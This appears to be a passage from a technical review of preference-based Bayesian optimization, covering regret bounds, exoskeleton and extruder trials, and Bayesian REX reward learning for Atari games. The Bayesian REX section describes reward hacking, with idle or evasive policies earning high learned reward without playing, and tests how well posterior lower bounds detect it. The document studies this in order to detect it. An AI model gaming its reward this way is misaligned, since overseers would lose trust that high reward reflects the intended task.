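But κ still determines how long the first round must be. The theorem applies only when T exceeds a minimum, T₀, which grows roughly as the fourth power of κ. Even with κ at about 22 and λ at 0.05, the value used in the experiments, the formula for T₀ requires more than 100,000 questions in the first round and more than ten billion in total. The MaxMinLCB bound also falls below T/2 only once T reaches the order of κ⁴. MR-LPF has a better growth rate, but its theorem gives no guarantee for a search of realistic length when some pairs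 are lopsided.

### Synthetic functions and restaurants

Kayal and colleagues compared MR-LPF with MaxMinLCB, averaging results over 60 runs. They built three one-input functions from a squared exponential kernel and two Matérn kernels, and asked 300 questions about each. They also asked 2,000 questions about the Ackley function, which has many local peaks.

A more realistic test used 275 Philadelphia restaurants and 20 users from Yelp, a review site. A language model turned each restaurant's reviews into 32 numbers, which were the inputs. Each user's star ratings served as utilities, and a simulated user answered 2,000 questions per run.

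MR-LPF had lower regret in every test. Its average regret stayed high and nearly flat during the early rounds, then dropped sharply whenever it eliminated options.

These results are encouraging for the method, but they don't test the theorem. For the Yelp data, the theorem would require intervals at least about 9 times the model's uncertainty measure, while the tuned multiplier was 0.1. The best multiplier for MaxMinLCB was 2, the largest value tried, so a larger one might have improved its results. The Yelp data also contain only 2,563 reviews for 5,500 combinations of user and restaurant, so an algorithm had to fill in more than half the ratings. In practice, 2,000 questions is also more than most diners would answer to find one restaurant.

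A better bound also doesn't guarantee a better search. Pásztor and colleagues tested several rules for choosing pairs on eight problems, using the same confidence intervals for all of them. With those intervals, POP-BO is equivalent to an older rule called MultiSBM, which had lower regret than MaxMinLCB on four problems and higher regret on the other four, even though POP-BO's bound is weaker than MaxMinLCB's.

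### Results from 2026

In September 2026, two groups removed κ from the main term of the bound without assuming a kernel. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, propose GINOP, which chooses both options together by maximising

(estimated utility of x) + (estimated utility of x′) + (uncertainty about their difference)

The last term is zero when x and x′ are the same, which discourages pointless questions. Applied to kernels, the bound is

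Γ(T)√T + κΓ(T)³

up to constants and logarithms. Here κ appears only once and multiplies a term that grows slowly for smooth kernels. With κ = 22,028, that term falls below T/2 once T exceeds about 44,000 × Γ(T)³. This is still a lot of questions, but for smooth kernels it is far fewer than a minimum proportional to κ⁴. For rough kernels, MR-LPF has the better guarantee, since Γ(T)√T grows faster than T in the four-input Matérn example.

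Ben Yahmed and colleagues also ran a separate test of MR-LPF. On the Ackley function with 30 options and 2,000 questions, it had about the same regret as GINOP, and both did clearly better than POP-BO and MaxMinLCB.

The method of Zhang and colleagues allows the best option to depend on context, such as which user is asking. It picks the option with the highest estimated utility, then a second option that is promising or whose difference from the first is uncertain. In their analysis, the number of questions with large errors can grow exponentially with the range of utilities, but only logarithmically with T.

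The theory is less complete when people compare whole sequences of actions, as in the robot examples. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) proves that regret can grow more slowly than T in this setting, but it is not known whether its method can reach the best possible rate. When feedback comes as scores, the only known way to reach that rate is to divide the options into regions, which doesn't work when feedback covers a whole sequence.

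### What the guarantees assume

The three bounds from 2024 and 2025 assume that the search uses the right kernel, that the Bradley–Terry formula describes the person's errors, and that the utility function's norm is below a known limit. In practice, nobody knows this limit, so Xu and colleagues suggest doubling the assumed limit whenever the fitted function matches the answers poorly. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) replaces the kernel with a very wide neural network, but its bound still depends on κ and on a measure of complexity similar to Γ(T).

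The full MR-LPF bound also contains the logarithm of the number of options, which is infinite when the options form a continuous range. The usual remedy is to search a fine grid over the range instead.

These methods are called Bayesian optimization, but their guarantees apply to any fixed utility function whose norm is below the limit, not to a posterior. With a squared exponential or Matérn kernel, almost every function drawn from the Gaussian process prior has an infinite norm on a continuous range, so the guarantees don't cover it. They also don't establish that the posteriors in the earlier sections are accurate, or how many questions a search based on one of them will need.

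## Tuning devices to their users: exoskeleton gaits and other human trials

A person who has to walk in an exoskeleton before each answer can manage about 30 questions, whereas the simulated judges in the previous section answered up to 2,000 each. Researchers at Caltech tested preference-based searches under this limit with Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints that lets people with paralysis walk without crutches.

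Pairwise comparisons are well suited to assessing comfort because no instrument measures it directly. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) also recorded users' energy use, but it did not indicate which gaits they preferred, since the device does the work of walking.

### Six numbers that define a gait

The main study is Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*. Six able-bodied volunteers, all new to exoskeletons, each took part for about two hours, half of which was setup. The search covered six gait parameters:

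| Parameter | Range searched | Learned best values across the six users |
|---|---|---|
| Step length | 8–18 cm | 8.4–17.7 cm |
| Step duration | 0.85–1.15 s | 0.92–1.11 s |
| Step width | 25–30 cm | 25.6–28.5 cm |
| Maximum step height | 6.5–7.5 cm | 6.5–6.9 cm |
| Sideways pelvis tilt (roll) | 5.5–9.5° | 6.4–8.6° |
| Forward pelvis tilt (pitch) | 10.5–14.5° | 10.9–13.5° |

Tucker and colleagues use the 2005 utility model with a Laplace approximation, but they found that the Bradley–Terry likelihood worked better than the probit. They divide the utility difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a noise constant c, set to half the prior standard deviation of the utilities. If two gaits differ in utility by one prior standard deviation, the model gives an 88 per cent probability that the user will pick the better one.

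### Searching along random lines

With ten values per parameter there are a million possible gaits, and their covariance matrix would have a trillion entries. The 2020 method, LineCoSpar, therefore considers one line through the six-dimensional range at a time. Each trial goes as follows:

1. Draw a line in a random direction through the gait with the highest posterior mean.
2. Compute the posterior for evenly spaced gaits on that line and for all gaits that already have feedback.
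3. Draw one utility function from this posterior and pick the gait where it is highest (Thompson sampling).
4. Let the user walk with this gait for as long as they like, then ask whether it was better or worse than the previous one. The user may also answer "no preference", which adds nothing to the data.
5. Let the user suggest a change, such as a shorter step.

With ten gaits per line, the posterior in the thirtieth trial covers at most 68 gaits.

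Like POP-BO, this scheme needs only one new option per question, so thirty walks give up to 29 comparisons rather than the 15 from separate pairs. The 2019 study used this scheme because users had trouble remembering more than two gaits at once.

The model records a suggestion as a preference for the suggested gait over the one just tried, although the user has never tried the suggested gait. Suggestions made the search faster in simulations, but the simulated user suggested only real improvements. New exoskeleton users will sometimes be wrong, so it seems sensible to give suggestions less weight than comparisons, as the 2019 method allowed.

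### Checking the learned gait against fresh choices

Nobody knows a user's true best gait, so regret can't be calculated. In the 2019 study, three people tried 15 step lengths over 20 trials. Each then walked with the step lengths that had the highest, middle and lowest estimated utility, in random order, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched the model's. Each had a one in six chance of matching at random, so the results are decent evidence that the model's estimates distinguished good step lengths from bad ones.

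The 2020 study used a harder check, in which each user compared the learned best gait with four random gaits after 30 trials, without being told that the search had ended. Four users preferred the learned gait all four times, one preferred it three times and one only once. The learned gait therefore won 20 of 24 comparisons. If users had chosen at random, the probability of 20 or more wins would have been less than one in a thousand.

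But a gait can beat random gaits without being close to the best. If the user never made a mistake, a gait better than 80 per cent of the alternatives would win all four comparisons 41 per cent of the time. For the user who chose the learned gait only once, the search may have failed, the user's preferences may have changed, or the result may have been bad luck, and four comparisons are too few to tell which.

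The exoskeleton study also had no control condition. In the mini-golf study described earlier, people compared the results of chosen and random questions side by side, but the exoskeleton users never tried a gait learned from 30 random trials. The exoskeleton study therefore shows that the whole procedure finds decent gaits, but not how much the sampling rule contributes.

### Labels for gaits and a region to avoid

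LineCoSpar learns little about gaits far from the best one. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) is designed to map a user's preferences more widely without repeatedly giving them gaits that feel unsafe. Users labelled every gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good", and could also compare it with the previous one.

Three thresholds, b₁ to b₃, divide the utility scale into the four labels. With b₀ = −∞, b₄ = ∞ and g as the logistic function,

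P(label j) = g((bⱼ − f(x))/c) − g((bⱼ₋₁ − f(x))/c)

This term multiplies the comparison likelihood, so both kinds of answer update the same utilities. Each label carries up to two bits. Because the thresholds are fixed in advance, labels also help determine the level of a utility, which comparisons can't do.

The search chooses the gait with the highest information gain among those that satisfy

posterior mean + λ × posterior standard deviation > b₁

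The human trials used λ = 0.45. If the posterior is normal, this rule allows any gait with at least a 33 per cent chance of being better than "very bad". Li and colleagues argue that this lenient standard is acceptable because users can tolerate an occasional uncomfortable gait, unlike in applications where one bad choice is catastrophic. Setting λ to −0.45 would raise the required chance to 67 per cent.

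Three able-bodied people each tried 30 of the 1,750 possible gaits, plus 10 more for validation. Most of the predicted labels were within one category of the user's own label. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because always guessing "neutral" would be within one category for every gait except the "very bad" ones, which Li and colleagues tried to avoid in validation. They acknowledge that the labels were very noisy, and had expected them to be noisier than comparisons, since a consistent label requires the user to remember all the earlier gaits.

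### When making an option is expensive

An exoskeleton can load a new gait from a library almost immediately. In other applications, someone has to make each option first. Erarslan, Sevilla Salcedo and colleagues (2025), in *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, separate the cost p of making an option from the cost e of judging a pair. The table gives the cost per comparison in minutes for three strategies:

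| Strategy | Formula | p = 1, e = 10 | p = 10, e = 10 | p = 10, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two new options | 2p + e | 12 | 30 | 21 |
| Compare one new option with the previous one | p + e | 11 | 20 | 11 |
| Compare one new option with each of the last five | p/5 + e | 10.2 | 12 | 3 |

Reusing an option saves the effort of making a new one, but it isn't always the best use of a budget, because five comparisons that share an option test fewer different options than five separate ones. Simulations with a fixed budget used EUBO, Lin and colleagues' rule for choosing pairs, which qEUBO extends. Comparing two new options worked best when making them used very little of the budget, though reusing the previous option was only slightly worse. Reusing the previous option was best when making an option and comparing a pair used similar amounts, and five comparisons per option were best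 when making options used most of the budget.

Shao and colleagues found that reusing options harmed the search, partly because they counted only the questions asked and not the effort of producing the options.

Erarslan and colleagues' method always compares the new option with the previous one. This suits products that spoil or cool, because older samples would be unfit for comparison. The method chooses each new option by how much information the comparison is expected to give about the highest achievable utility.

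### "Can't tell" as an answer

LineCoSpar discards "no preference" answers, although they suggest that two utilities are close. Erarslan and colleagues keep them, using a probit version of the "about equal" answer described earlier. The person reports a preference only if the noisy utility difference exceeds a threshold γ, the just-noticeable difference, in either direction. If d is the true advantage of the new option,

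P(new preferred) = Φ( (d − γ) / (√2 σ) )

The formula for the previous option has −d in place of d, and the remaining probability goes to "can't tell". With √2σ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the probability of "can't tell" is 38 per cent when the two options are equally good. If the new option is better by one unit, the probabilities are 69 per cent for the new option, 24 per cent for "can't tell" and 7 per cent for the previous option. The model learns γ from the answers.

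In simulations where 10 to 34 per cent of random pairs were too close for the simulated person to tell apart, this method had the lowest average regret on all seven test functions after 30 rounds. On the Branin function, for example, its regret was 0.020, against 0.031 for the same method with γ fixed at zero. When the simulated person could always tell the options apart, EUBO had lower regret. The simulated answers came from the same response model that the method assumes, so these results show how much the threshold helps if people behave that way.

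A real "can't tell" may mean either that two options seem equally good or that the person hasn't formed a view. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case indifference and the second incomplete preferences. An operator who finds two samples bad in different ways may have incomplete preferences, but the threshold model treats the samples' utilities as nearly equal.

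Ou and colleagues studied six feedback interfaces with 360 people and recommend letting people rank several options at once and show how far apart those options are. This is practical for the text summaries and image colours in their study, but less practical for gaits, because users can remember only a few of them.

### Three operators and a meat substitute

Erarslan and colleagues tested their method on an extruder that turns plant protein into a fibrous meat substitute. The operator sets the temperature, water feed rate and screw speed, then waits 5 to 10 minutes for the new product to come out. Judging the product takes about as long and has to happen while it is warm.

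Three operators with different levels of experience each completed 30 rounds. The first 15 used settings fixed in advance and the rest used settings chosen by the method. Each operator answered "can't tell" two to four times. All three found the final product good enough for the next stage of research. They then made one to four attempts to beat it by any means they liked, and none preferred the results.

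This is a better check than a comparison with random settings, since the operators were trying to win. But a few attempts at the end of a long session are a weak benchmark, and Erarslan and colleagues say that the comparison was not controlled. It is also unclear whether the method saves time, since 30 rounds at 10 to 20 minutes each take 5 to 10 hours, while manually tuning a new mixture can take a full working day. The benefit may be greater for inexperienced operators, who would otherwise depend on trial and error.

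Realistic production costs are hard to include in a trial. In *Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices* (2026), participants rated the comfort of different joysticks, but the researchers made the parts beforehand because the sessions were too short to make them in.

### Adding measurements to the same posterior

Some of the information that comparisons provide may be available more cheaply from a sensor or a simulation. A Gaussian process can use both. If yᵢ is a measurement of f(xᵢ) with normal noise of standard deviation s, then

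posterior ∝ prior × (product of Φ(zₖ) over comparisons) × (product of φ((yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/s) over measurements)

In the earlier example, u and v have independent N(0, 1) priors and √2σ = 1. If someone measures f(v) as 0.6, with s = 0.5, the posterior mean of f(v) becomes 0.48 and its variance falls to 0.2. If v then beats u, the mean of f(v) rises only to 0.56, while that of f(u) falls from 0 to −0.41. Without the measurement, the win would have moved both means by 0.46. Because the measurement has already reduced the uncertainty about f(v), the comparison mostly provides information about f(u).

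The difficulty is that a measurement and a preference may not concern the same quantity. Two 2026 papers handle this in opposite ways.

Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, treat the passenger's preference as the truth and the measurement as a rough guide. They tune five weights that determine how strongly a self-driving car avoids acceleration and sudden changes in it. A simulation scores each setting by how closely the car's speed resembles that of a range of human drivers. In their more successful model, the passenger's utility is

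f(x) = g(x) + δ(x)

where g is the simulated score and δ is a correction with its own Gaussian process prior. The simulation runs determine g, so the comparisons only have to show where this passenger differs from typical drivers. Their other model gives the score and the utility a joint prior and learns the correlation between them. It was less consistent, probably because that correlation is hard to estimate from little data.

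After 100 simulation runs and no comparisons, both models recommended settings as good as those the comparison-only method found after 10 to 15 comparisons. Each comparison takes two drives, so this saves 20 to 30 drives. The combined models also proposed fewer bad settings, which matters when a person is in the car. However, Theiner and colleagues used a simulated passenger who judged speed profiles by their resemblance to one driver's, which is almost the same criterion as the score. A real passenger may care about things the score leaves out, and the saving would then be smaller. For the Atalante exoskeleton, using energy use as the score would not have reduced the number of comparisons needed.

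*Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) instead treats the measured quantity as the truth and an expert's comparisons as less costly hints about it. At each step, the method calculates how much a measurement or a comparison is expected to improve the final recommendation, divides this by its cost, and takes the action with the higher ratio. For example, it would choose a comparison with an expected improvement of 0.15 and a cost of 1 (a ratio of 0.15) over a measurement with an expected improvement of 0.4 and a cost of 5 (a ratio of 0.08).

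On a six-input test function with that cost ratio, comparisons made up 95 per cent of the early part of the search and 4 per cent of the last part. Comparisons help to find a promising region quickly, but each gives only one bit of information, so refining a good design with them is slow. When measurements cost half as much as comparisons, the method used no comparisons. In most tests, it improved as quickly as a comparison-only search at first and ended with results at least as good as those of measurement-only searches, so its main saving comes early in the search.

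All of these experts were simulated too, and they judged the true objective with random errors. Haltia and colleagues acknowledge that a real expert may have a wrong mental model of the objective. This would cause persistent errors, which their method treats as independent noise. A correction term like δ would be a natural remedy.

### Fatigue, drift and order

Human trials are most useful for finding out which assumptions fail, because a simulated judge has a fixed utility function, never gets tired and has no memory of the last question.

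Drift in users' preferences is probably the biggest concern for exoskeletons. *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* (Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people needed about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days, to adapt fully to an exoskeleton. The 2020 volunteers had about an hour. A long step that felt alarming in the third trial may have felt fine in the twenty-fifth, but the model gives both answers equal weight. Tucker and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work. Adding the trial number as an input to the kernel would let old answers count for less, but the search would then need more trials.

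Order effects are especially a problem when each option is compared with the previous one, because the new option always comes second. If users slightly favour whatever they tried last, every comparison overstates the new gait's advantage, and these errors add up along the chain, so later gaits look better than earlier ones. Fatigue would have the opposite effect if it made each gait feel worse than the last. The model can reveal either problem only when the search returns to a gait similar to an earlier one. Repeating an early gait near the end would test for both with one extra walk. Neither LineCoSpar nor the extruder method includes a term for order, although the Bradley–Terry package by Mattos and Ramos does.

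The samples are also very small, with three people in the 2019 study, six in 2020, three in the labelling study and three at the extruder. Samples of this size can still show that people differ. The learned step lengths in the 2020 study covered almost the whole range, and although some of that spread must be estimation error, a single default gait would probably have suited some users badly. But there were too few people to tell how often the method fails. None of the exoskeleton users had paralysis, and Tucker and colleagues expect people with paralysis to have different preferences.

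### The missing comparison with simpler methods

At a minimum, users should prefer the optimised setting to the one they started with. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, one participant completed a comparison-based search that did not use a Bayesian model, then preferred the starting setting to both the optimised setting and a generic one. The Atalante trials did not include a default gait in their final checks, so a similar failure could have gone unnoticed.

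Users can also tune a device themselves, without a preference model. Schäfer and colleagues gave 11 people a remote control for four timing parameters of a hip exoskeleton. The participants took 11 minutes on average to find a combination they liked, typically after trying about 30, and walking with it used 17 per cent less energy than walking with the motors inactive. They tried about as many combinations as users in the 2020 study did, in a fifth of the time. The two devices are too different for a direct comparison, since a hip exoskeleton only assists a person who is already walking and can change its settings mid-stride. Participants also changed one parameter at a time in 97.5 per cent of cases, so they could miss good combinations that a model should be better at finding. A fair test would give the same people equal time with both methods, then let them choose blind between the two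 results and the default.

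## A posterior over rewards for Atari games: Bayesian REX

Six numbers describe an exoskeleton gait, but a game of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks, involves hundreds or thousands of decisions. The usual approach is to learn a reward for each state of the game (roughly, what is on the screen at one moment). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects over a game.

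*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which computes a posterior over rewards from ranked recordings of play. Brown and colleagues used it to train policies without access to the game score, and to estimate how badly a policy might do under the unknown true reward.

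### Why older methods needed a planner

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, infers a reward from demonstrations of good play. It assumes that the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability

P(a in s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / (sum over all actions b of exp(βQ(s, b)))

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then playing perfectly, and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. The formula extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. Q is hard to compute because a program has to work out the best way to play under each candidate reward, and MCMC needs the likelihood of every candidate it considers. Brown and colleagues estimate that each sample for an Atari game would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor, so 100,000 samples would take over a century.

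Bayesian REX learns from comparisons between whole trajectories. The likelihood of each comparison is the Bradley–Terry formula with βR(i) as the utility of trajectory i, where R(i) is the total reward over its states. The program can compute this likelihood without planning, by adding up the rewards along trajectories it already has.

With enough rankings, good demonstrations may not be needed. Brown and colleagues tested this on 100 small grid worlds, where planning is quick enough to run both methods, and measured the loss in return compared with perfect play. Ten ranked recordings of random movement gave Bayesian REX a loss of 0.019, about the same as the older method's 0.020 with ten perfect demonstrations. With five of each, the loss was 0.421 for Bayesian REX and 0.033 for the older method. The older method also did better when both methods had only perfect demonstrations, and Bayesian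 REX had to create comparisons by ranking these above random movement.

### From pixels to a posterior

The method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network, the encoder, to turn four consecutive frames of the game into 64 numbers, the features φ(s).
2. Freeze the encoder and define the reward as a weighted sum of the features, w·φ(s).
3. Add up each feature over each ranked trajectory and store the totals.
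4. Sample weight vectors w by MCMC, using the rankings as data.

The encoder has to learn useful features without the game score, so Brown and colleagues trained it on five tasks at once. Four are self-supervised, meaning the right answers come from the recordings themselves. In three of these, a simple model uses the encoder's features to predict which action led from one state to the next, what the next state will be, and how much time separates two states. In the fourth, another network uses the features to redraw the screen. Predicting the action requires information about the player's own movements, and predicting the time gap requires information about longer-term progress. The fifth task is to predict which of two clips came from the higher-ranked trajectory.

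The third step is what makes sampling fast. Since the reward is linear in the features,

R(i) = sum over states of w·φ(s) = w·Φ(i)

where Φ(i) is the vector of feature totals for trajectory i. Suppose there are 12 trajectories of 2,000 states each. If the whole network could change, every candidate reward would need 24,000 passes through it. With a frozen encoder, the program makes those passes once, and each candidate then takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications, however long the games were. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, using the 66 comparisons among 12 trajectories.

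To propose a new sample, the program adds a little normal noise to the current weights and rescales them so that their squares sum to one. It accepts the proposal if its posterior density is higher than that of the current weights. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the proposal's density divided by the current one.

### Four candidate rewards

Suppose the encoder for a brick-breaking game has only two features, bricks broken and minutes played. Someone ranks three trajectories from worst to best:

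- 1 brick in 2 minutes
- 2 bricks in 3 minutes
- 4 bricks in 4 minutes

The feature totals are (1, 2), (2, 3) and (4, 4). Four weight vectors have equal prior probability, and β = 1. For the weights (0.8, 0.6), the weighted totals are 2.0, 3.4 and 5.6. The differences in the three comparisons are 1.4, 3.6 and 2.2, which give probabilities of 0.80, 0.97 and 0.90, with a product of 0.70.

| Weights (bricks, minutes) | Likelihood of the ranking | Posterior |
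|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): bricks only | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| (0, 1): time only | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| (0.8, 0.6): both | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| (0.8, −0.6): bricks, with a penalty for time | 0.31 | 0.15 |

If the sampler is at (0.8, 0.6) and proposes (0.8, −0.6), it accepts with probability 0.31/0.70 = 0.44.

All four rewards rank the trajectories correctly because the better games were also longer, so the ranking provides little information about whether time has value in itself. That question makes no difference for ordinary games but matters a great deal for a player who sits idle for 40 minutes without releasing the ball. The table compares this idle player with one who breaks 6 bricks in 6 minutes.

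| Weights | Return of the active player | Return of the idle player |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 6.0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 6.0 | 40 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 8.4 | 24 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1.2 | −24 |
| Posterior mean | 6.1 | 13.5 |
| 5th percentile | 1.2 | −24 |

The idle player has the higher mean but a far worse 5th percentile. Bayesian REX can use this difference to detect reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high learned reward without doing what people wanted.

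### Scores on five games

Brown and colleagues gave Bayesian REX 12 recordings of mediocre play per game, ranked by the hidden game score. They trained one policy on the posterior mean of the reward and another on the most probable reward. They compared these policies with those from T-REX, which finds a single maximum-likelihood reward from the same rankings, and GAIL, which imitates the demonstrator's behaviour and can't use rankings. Each figure is the average game score over 30 plays.

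| Game | Best recording | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, most probable reward | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

With the mean reward, Bayesian REX beat T-REX on three of five games and beat the best recording on all five. Learning a posterior therefore didn't make the policies worse overall.

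It is less clear that the posterior made them better. T-REX trained its network only on the rankings and squashed the rewards before training a policy, so the methods differ in more than the posterior. The encoder also matters a lot. When Brown and colleagues trained it without the ranking task, both policies scored zero on Enduro and under 200 on Beam Rider. Compared with training it on all the tasks, training it on the ranking task alone lowered the Beam Rider scores to about 4,000 but raised the Space Invaders scores to about 1,400.

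An earlier version of the method, in Brown and Niekum's *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), gave quite different results. It used an encoder trained only on rankings and rescaled the weights so their absolute values summed to one. On Beam Rider, it scored 879 with the mean reward and 1,843 with the most probable reward, both well below T-REX.

### A lower bound on a policy's return

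The posterior can also be used to evaluate a policy before anyone relies on it. Brown and colleagues ran each policy for 100 games, averaged the feature totals and multiplied the result by every sampled weight vector. This gives a posterior distribution for the policy's expected return, whose 5th percentile is a 95 per cent lower bound. The same 100 games can be used for every sample because the rewards share the same features.

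Since the scale of the learned reward is arbitrary, the bounds are useful only for comparing policies.

The tests used four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the true score. In Beam Rider, their true scores were 481, 703, 1,829 and 2,587, and their lower bounds were in the same order, at 7.9, 11.9, 24.9 and 31.5. But better policies also played longer games, so a reward for survival alone could have produced that order. Brown and colleagues therefore added an idle policy, which scores zero in every game.

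| Game | Idle policy, mean | Idle policy, lower bound | Policy D, mean | Policy D, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Breakout | 41.2 | 1.0 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Enduro | 245.9 | −31.7 | 526.2 | 192.9 |
| Seaquest | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 | 3.8 | 150.5 | 63.8 |

The posterior mean ranked the idle policy above policy D in three games. The lower bound corrected this in Beam Rider and Breakout but not in Seaquest, where almost every sampled reward gave a high return to nearly 100,000 steps of doing nothing. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean alone ranked the idle policy below policy D.

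It also raised a false alarm in Breakout, where the policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points, ten times as many as policy D, but had a lower bound of −370. The best recording scored only 32, so the rankings contained no evidence about whether breaking the upper rows of bricks was desirable. A poor lower bound therefore shows that a policy has gone beyond the evidence, which may be because it is cheating or because it plays very well.

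A person can settle the question with another ranking. Brown and colleagues added one game played by the successful Breakout policy, ranked above the recordings, and one played by the idle policy, ranked below them. The successful policy's lower bound rose to 289, and the idle policy's fell to −13.5. In Seaquest, adding one idle game lowered the idle policy's bound from 842.5 to −578.2.

### Cheaper measures of uncertainty

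An ensemble is a common alternative to a posterior. It consists of several networks trained from different random starts, and their disagreement is the measure of uncertainty. Brown and colleagues trained five T-REX networks this way. They also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of one network to produce varied predictions.

Dropout failed to detect the idle policy in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest, where it gave that policy a higher lower bound than policy D. The ensemble gave the idle policy a smaller lower bound than any of the four saved policies in every game, including Seaquest. However, it ranked policy A above the much better policy D in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest. Bayesian REX was therefore more reliable for comparing ordinary policies, but the ensemble was better at detecting this form of cheating.

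### When a policy has trained on the learned reward

The most worrying result concerns Bayesian REX's own policy, which was trained on the most probable reward from the posterior. Brown and colleagues compared its first 2,000 steps in Beam Rider with those of two other policies. One was trained on the true score, and the other survived without playing properly by moving left and right between the enemies' lines of fire.

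| Policy | True score | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 2,135 | 19.5 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 649 | 38.1 |
| Moving left and right | 2 | 10.2 |

The bound identified the trick but ranked the other two policies in the wrong order. The 2019 version made the same mistake on Beam Rider, giving a bound of 61.2 to a policy that scored 879 and a bound of 9.6 to one that scored 2,619. Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted to the rankings. The 2020 version's self-supervised tasks were meant to reduce this overfitting but did not remove the problem.

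This is a serious weakness, because policies trained to maximise a learned reward are the ones that most need checking. Training searches for behaviour that the learned reward overrates, and other sampled rewards may overrate it too if they rely on the same features. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of error systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that optimising a wrongly learned reward drives a policy into situations outside the training data, where its learned reward is high but its true reward is low. Irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the ranking, errors in the ranking and missing information about the state can all make this worse.

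Brown and colleagues used the bounds only to judge finished policies. A later method, BROIL, takes the posterior into account while training the policy.

### What the posterior leaves out

The posterior covers only the 64 weights in the last layer and leaves out uncertainty about the encoder. If two policies have the same feature totals, every sampled reward gives them the same return, so the posterior for the difference has zero variance. For example, if the encoder did not represent the ball in Breakout, the model would assign no uncertainty to the difference in return between two policies that differed only in the ball's movement. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds hold only if the features are good, and leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

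Bayesian REX also uses the rankings twice, first to help train the encoder and then as the data for the posterior. This probably makes the posterior too narrow, but with 12 trajectories and 64 weights, much uncertainty should remain.

Human judgement played almost no part in these tests, because the rankings came from the game score and so had no errors. One of the researchers recorded different styles of play for the evaluation. In Space Invaders, the lower bound was higher for hiding behind a barrier without shooting than for shooting half of the columns of aliens, because the hiding player survived longer. When all the recordings were cut to 600 steps, the three highest-scoring styles ranked highest.

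### The length of the weight vector

As with the noise level in the probit model, the scale of w and β can't be separated. But fixing both β and the length of w at 1 assumes a particular level of consistency in the rankings. For example, the mean returns of policies A and B in Beam Rider differ by 5.6. Under the model, someone comparing two games that far apart would choose the better one 99.6 per cent of the time. This assumption is harmless when the game score supplies the ranking, but a person might be less reliable.

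The choice of normalisation also affects which reward is most probable. In the brick-breaking example, scaling the weights so that their absolute values sum to one, as the 2019 version did, shrinks (0.8, 0.6) to (0.57, 0.43) but leaves (1, 0) unchanged. With the same data, the posterior probability of "both" falls from 0.34 to 0.30 and that of "bricks only" rises from 0.29 to 0.32, which makes "bricks only" the most probable reward.

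Brown and colleagues add a constraint that the lowest-ranked trajectory must have a total reward of at least zero. This can remove hypotheses, although they describe it as simply shifting the range of returns. In the example, the weights (0.8, −0.6) give the lowest-ranked trajectory a total of 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the constraint excludes them. No remaining hypothesis penalises time, and the idle player's 5th percentile rises from −24 to 0. A constraint like this favours rewards for survival, which could have contributed to the failure in Seaquest.

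*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models by merging them, shows how to learn the consistency instead of fixing it in advance. It requires the reward weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and infers a separate temperature, which corresponds to 1/β. The choices can determine both the weights and the temperature if the compared options differ in enough independent ways. The weights in Bayesian REX can be negative, so they would need a different constraint, such as unit length, but β could still be learned from the rankings.

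### Beyond the last layer

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compute a posterior that involves the whole network. They first train the network briefly and record how its parameters move. They extract 200 directions from these movements and let the parameters vary only along those directions. The posterior is a normal distribution over the 200 coordinates. After each answer, their method, PreferenceEKF, makes a linear approximation to the Bradley–Terry formula around the current estimate and updates the mean and covariance directly.

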